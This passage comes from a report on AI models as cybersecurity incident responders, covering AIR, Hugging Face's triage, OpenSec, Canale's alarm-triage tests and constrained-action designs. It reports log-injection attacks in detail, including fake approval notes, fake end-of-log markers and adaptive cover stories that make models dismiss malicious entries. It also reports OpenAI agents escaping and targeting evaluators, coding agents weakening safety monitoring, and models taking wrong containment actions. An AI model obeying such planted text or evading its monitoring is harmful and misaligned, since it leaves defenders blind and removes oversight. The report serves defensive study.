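Checking and responding together took less than 40 seconds on average, while the human decision in the earlier examples took 40 minutes. To test the preventive rules, the researchers ran a sample of tasks three times. The code agent caused 54 incidents in the first round, six in the second and none in the third, and the other two agents improved almost as much. Because the tasks were the same each time, the drop is good evidence that the agents stopped repeating their mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would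 avoid new ones.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, 50 for the embodied agent and 35 for the computer-use agent. But the computer-use agent completed only eight of its 35, so some of the others may have ended before reaching a step that could cause a false alarm. Even if all 85 were fair tests, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5%. At that rate, if one task in 1,000 involved an incident, under 3% of alarms would be real. The checks also made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing this delay by running the checks in parallel on a smaller, faster model.

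In one experiment, researchers removed the written remedy and let the agent work out its own. The share of incidents fixed fell from 92% to 81% for the embodied agent and from 98% to 77% for the computer-use agent, and responses took about 30% longer. GPT-5 was better at following a prepared remedy than at inventing one, which supports using pre-authorised actions even when a model decides whether to take them.

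GPT-5 also wrote some of the rules, after seeing three examples written by people. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but might miss other dangerous objects. Others were vague enough to increase false alarms, and some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. A person can correct such mistakes without slowing the response, because the review happens before any incident.

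AIR checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, which is often too late. In 18 of the 25 categories of code task, the harm could not be undone, for instance because the agent had posted a sensitive file online. These categories account for 445 of the 567 code incidents. In the wholesaler's case, AIR could still prevent a repeat, but only after the money had been lost.

The results also don't show how well AIR would work against an attacker who studies it and adapts, because the incidents came from fixed benchmark tasks. The agent judged its own actions, and an agent that has just obeyed a hidden instruction may still be misled by it when asked whether anything has gone wrong. People graded the experiments, so the success rates don't depend on the agent's own judgment, but a company using AIR wouldn't have those graders.

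### Models as analysts at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face's model-based triage detected a real intrusion but rated the danger too low to page anyone. The company then used analysis agents to read the full log of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face, the agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Such a saving would matter because a team can't revoke every compromised credential until it knows which ones they are.

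The team first tried commercial models hosted by other companies. Investigating the attack meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands to these models, and the providers' safety filters blocked the commands because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

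Such refusals can be a deliberate choice by the provider. In June, Anthropic said it had set its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, according to the technology news site The Stack. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, so Anthropic's filters may not have been involved. A company that relies on a hosted model should test it beforehand on records of a real attack. An attacker might also fill the logs with text meant to provoke a refusal.

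In both jobs, the models gave people information. Hugging Face does not report letting the models isolate machines or revoke credentials, so its experience is better evidence for using models as analysts than for letting them take such actions.

### Acting too readily and dismissing real attacks

In *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), a model responds to simulated incidents. In each one, an attacker sends a deceptive email, steals credentials, moves through the network and tries to take data. The model reads logs and emails, and can isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account.

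Four leading models from late 2025 handled 40 incidents each. They identified the real threat whenever they acted, but took at least one wrong containment measure in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, typically by the fourth of 15 steps, and made the most mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and made the fewest, but took no containment measure in 15 of its 40 incidents. Every model took about half or more of its measures before looking up trusted evidence about the target. Newer models may show more restraint, but a company should measure restraint separately from the ability to spot attacks.

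In Canale's experiments, Gemini 4 read each alarm and decided whether a person should see it. It removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed every alarm for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, did the same for 17. Nobody would have investigated those attacks, because their alarms would not have reached anyone.

In another of Canale's tests, software acted automatically on a model's verdicts and contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alarm instead, the team contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. If the number of compromised parts doubles every 20 minutes, an attack grows 1.4-fold in the shorter time and 2.7-fold in the longer one. At that rate, automation halved the typical size of the attacks it contained, but it contained 15 fewer.

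Human review also took more work. It required 76 reviews a day instead of six, which at 15 minutes each is 19 hours instead of an hour and a half. However, two of the 16 measures the software took each day were against harmless activity that resembled an attack. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

### How an attacker can mislead the responder

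An attacker writes part of the security log. A web server records the address a visitor requests and the username they try, so an attacker can put a message to the model in either. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that the attack and the message can arrive in the same request.

The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. When it had to label log entries as malicious or harmless, telling it to ignore its instructions never worked, but a false note that a security administrator had approved the entry made it label 68% of malicious entries harmless. Summaries were easier to corrupt. Without defences, a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict that all was well succeeded 96% of the time, and it still succeeded 38% of the time when the model had to choose from a few prepared answers. Across all the tests, the strongest defence cut the attacks' average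 success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

Newer models are harder to fool, but a plausible lie can still work. Canale used an attacker that saw the model's verdict and rewrote its message after each failure. Among attacks that flash-lite had at first recognised, the attacker got flash-lite to dismiss 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded 17% of the time on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate. The successful messages were cover stories, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised a suspicious program for an urgent repair.

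Telling a model to ignore instructions in the logs doesn't help against a cover story, because the story contains no instructions. The wholesaler's attacker could write in the price list that the finance manager had confirmed the new bank account by phone. A model might accept this, whereas the payment rule would check the protected log of phone calls, which would contain no record of the call.

An attacker can also plant false evidence that leads the responding model to harm the system it is meant to protect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which crafted requests placed misleading records in a system's monitoring data, leading the agents managing the system to compromise it. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. In Barnes's tests, when planted text fitted the context, models used details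 from it in their actions in 15% to 25% of incidents.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the parts of a log that the cloud provider generates from the parts that its clients supply. Software would link events using only the provider's parts, and the model would receive the clients' text clearly marked as data. The prototype only partly implements this separation. Separating the parts should make forged evidence easier to spot, but marking text as untrusted doesn't show whether a cover story in it is true.

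The responder's powers make it worth attacking, because an intruder who took it over could use them to lock out the defenders. An attacker could also benefit from influencing its verdicts. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that OpenAI's escaped agents targeted automated systems that evaluated models, but did not affect the records those systems reviewed.

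An AI responder might also misuse its powers when nobody is attacking it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine engineering work had weakened the company's safety monitoring (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

### Limits on the responder's powers

One safeguard is to restrict the model to a short list of permitted measures. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model chooses from six, including blocking a network address, stopping a program and disabling a user. The model names the measure and the target. Ordinary software then checks that the target has the right format and writes the command, so an attacker who misleads the model can't make it run arbitrary code. The software also limits how many measures it carries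 out at once and how soon it can repeat one against the same target.

In a live test, three simulated attacks set off 54 alarms, and the model proposed 41 measures, all of which required human approval. Thirty-six times, it correctly proposed blocking the address of an attacker who was guessing passwords. Once, it proposed stopping a program but named the wrong kind of target, an error the format check would have rejected. In the third attack, an intruder was using a valid account, and the model proposed blocking the intruder's address four times. It never proposed disabling the account, so the intruder could have returned from another address.

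The list therefore prevented dangerous commands but not poor choices. It also included deleting a file. CISA advises favouring reversible measures, and a company that follows this advice should leave deletion to a person, because quarantining the file stops the same harm and can be undone.

Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter in front of the model to catch malicious text. The model alone recognised 25% of 200 malicious inputs, while the filter caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log entries. But the filter raised the median time per request from 0.3 to 14 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a containment decision that would otherwise take minutes, but too long for checking every login.

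A second safeguard is to give the responder its own credentials, which no other agent can use and which permit only the listed measures. The wholesaler's responder could be allowed to hold a payment but not to release one, pay anyone or edit the logs. An attacker who took it over could then delay payments but not steal them.

The evidence for separate credentials is indirect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a cloud engineering system that combines identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. Every test run ended in either a verified result or a recorded failure. The tests don't show how much each protection contributed, because the system used them together. They also didn't involve responding to an attack.

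Making blocks expire limits how long a mistake lasts. None of these studies tested this, but arithmetic supports it. If a responder makes two mistaken blocks a day, as in Canale's simulation, and nobody lifts them, 60 will be in force after 30 days. If each block expires after 24 hours, only about two will be in force at once. Correct blocks expire too, so a person has to confirm those before they lapse.

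Xiao and colleagues propose that an agent should report how confident it is and pass uncertain cases to a person, but they did not test this. Canale tested it by letting a model dismiss an alarm only if the model stated at least 90% confidence and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9. This recovered six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had wrongly dismissed, but added about five false alarms a day. The other 11 were still missed because the model stated high confidence in its wrong judgements.

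A model's stated confidence can also be meaningless. Canale trained a small model on example answers that all gave a confidence of 90%. The model then gave 90% on every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped it from dismissing an alarm. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts made the model worse at judging types of attack missing from its training. It wrongly dismissed 36% of alarms about these attacks before the further training, and between 43% and 86% afterwards in six training runs.

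Limits on a model's authority are safer when they don't depend on the model's assessment of its own reliability. In Canale's final design, a fixed policy sends the most serious alarms straight to people, and the model may dismiss only the rest. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached people regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which missed none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new periods, it missed four of 23. An attacker that adapted its cover stories tried to conceal seven attacks and failed each time, although seven is a small sample.

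This design keeps the model's mistakes small, but gives up most of the advantage a model was supposed to have over fixed rules. The model never sees an attack that the detectors miss, so the whole system detected only 17% of attacks of types its rules had not been tuned for. Letting the model read the raw logs might help, but it would expose the model to far more text written by attackers and cost much more. Canale's simulated company produces about 420,000 events a day but only 85 alarms. At roughly $0.009 per call to Gemini 4, reading the alarms costs less than a dollar a day, while a separate call for every event would cost about $3,800 a day.
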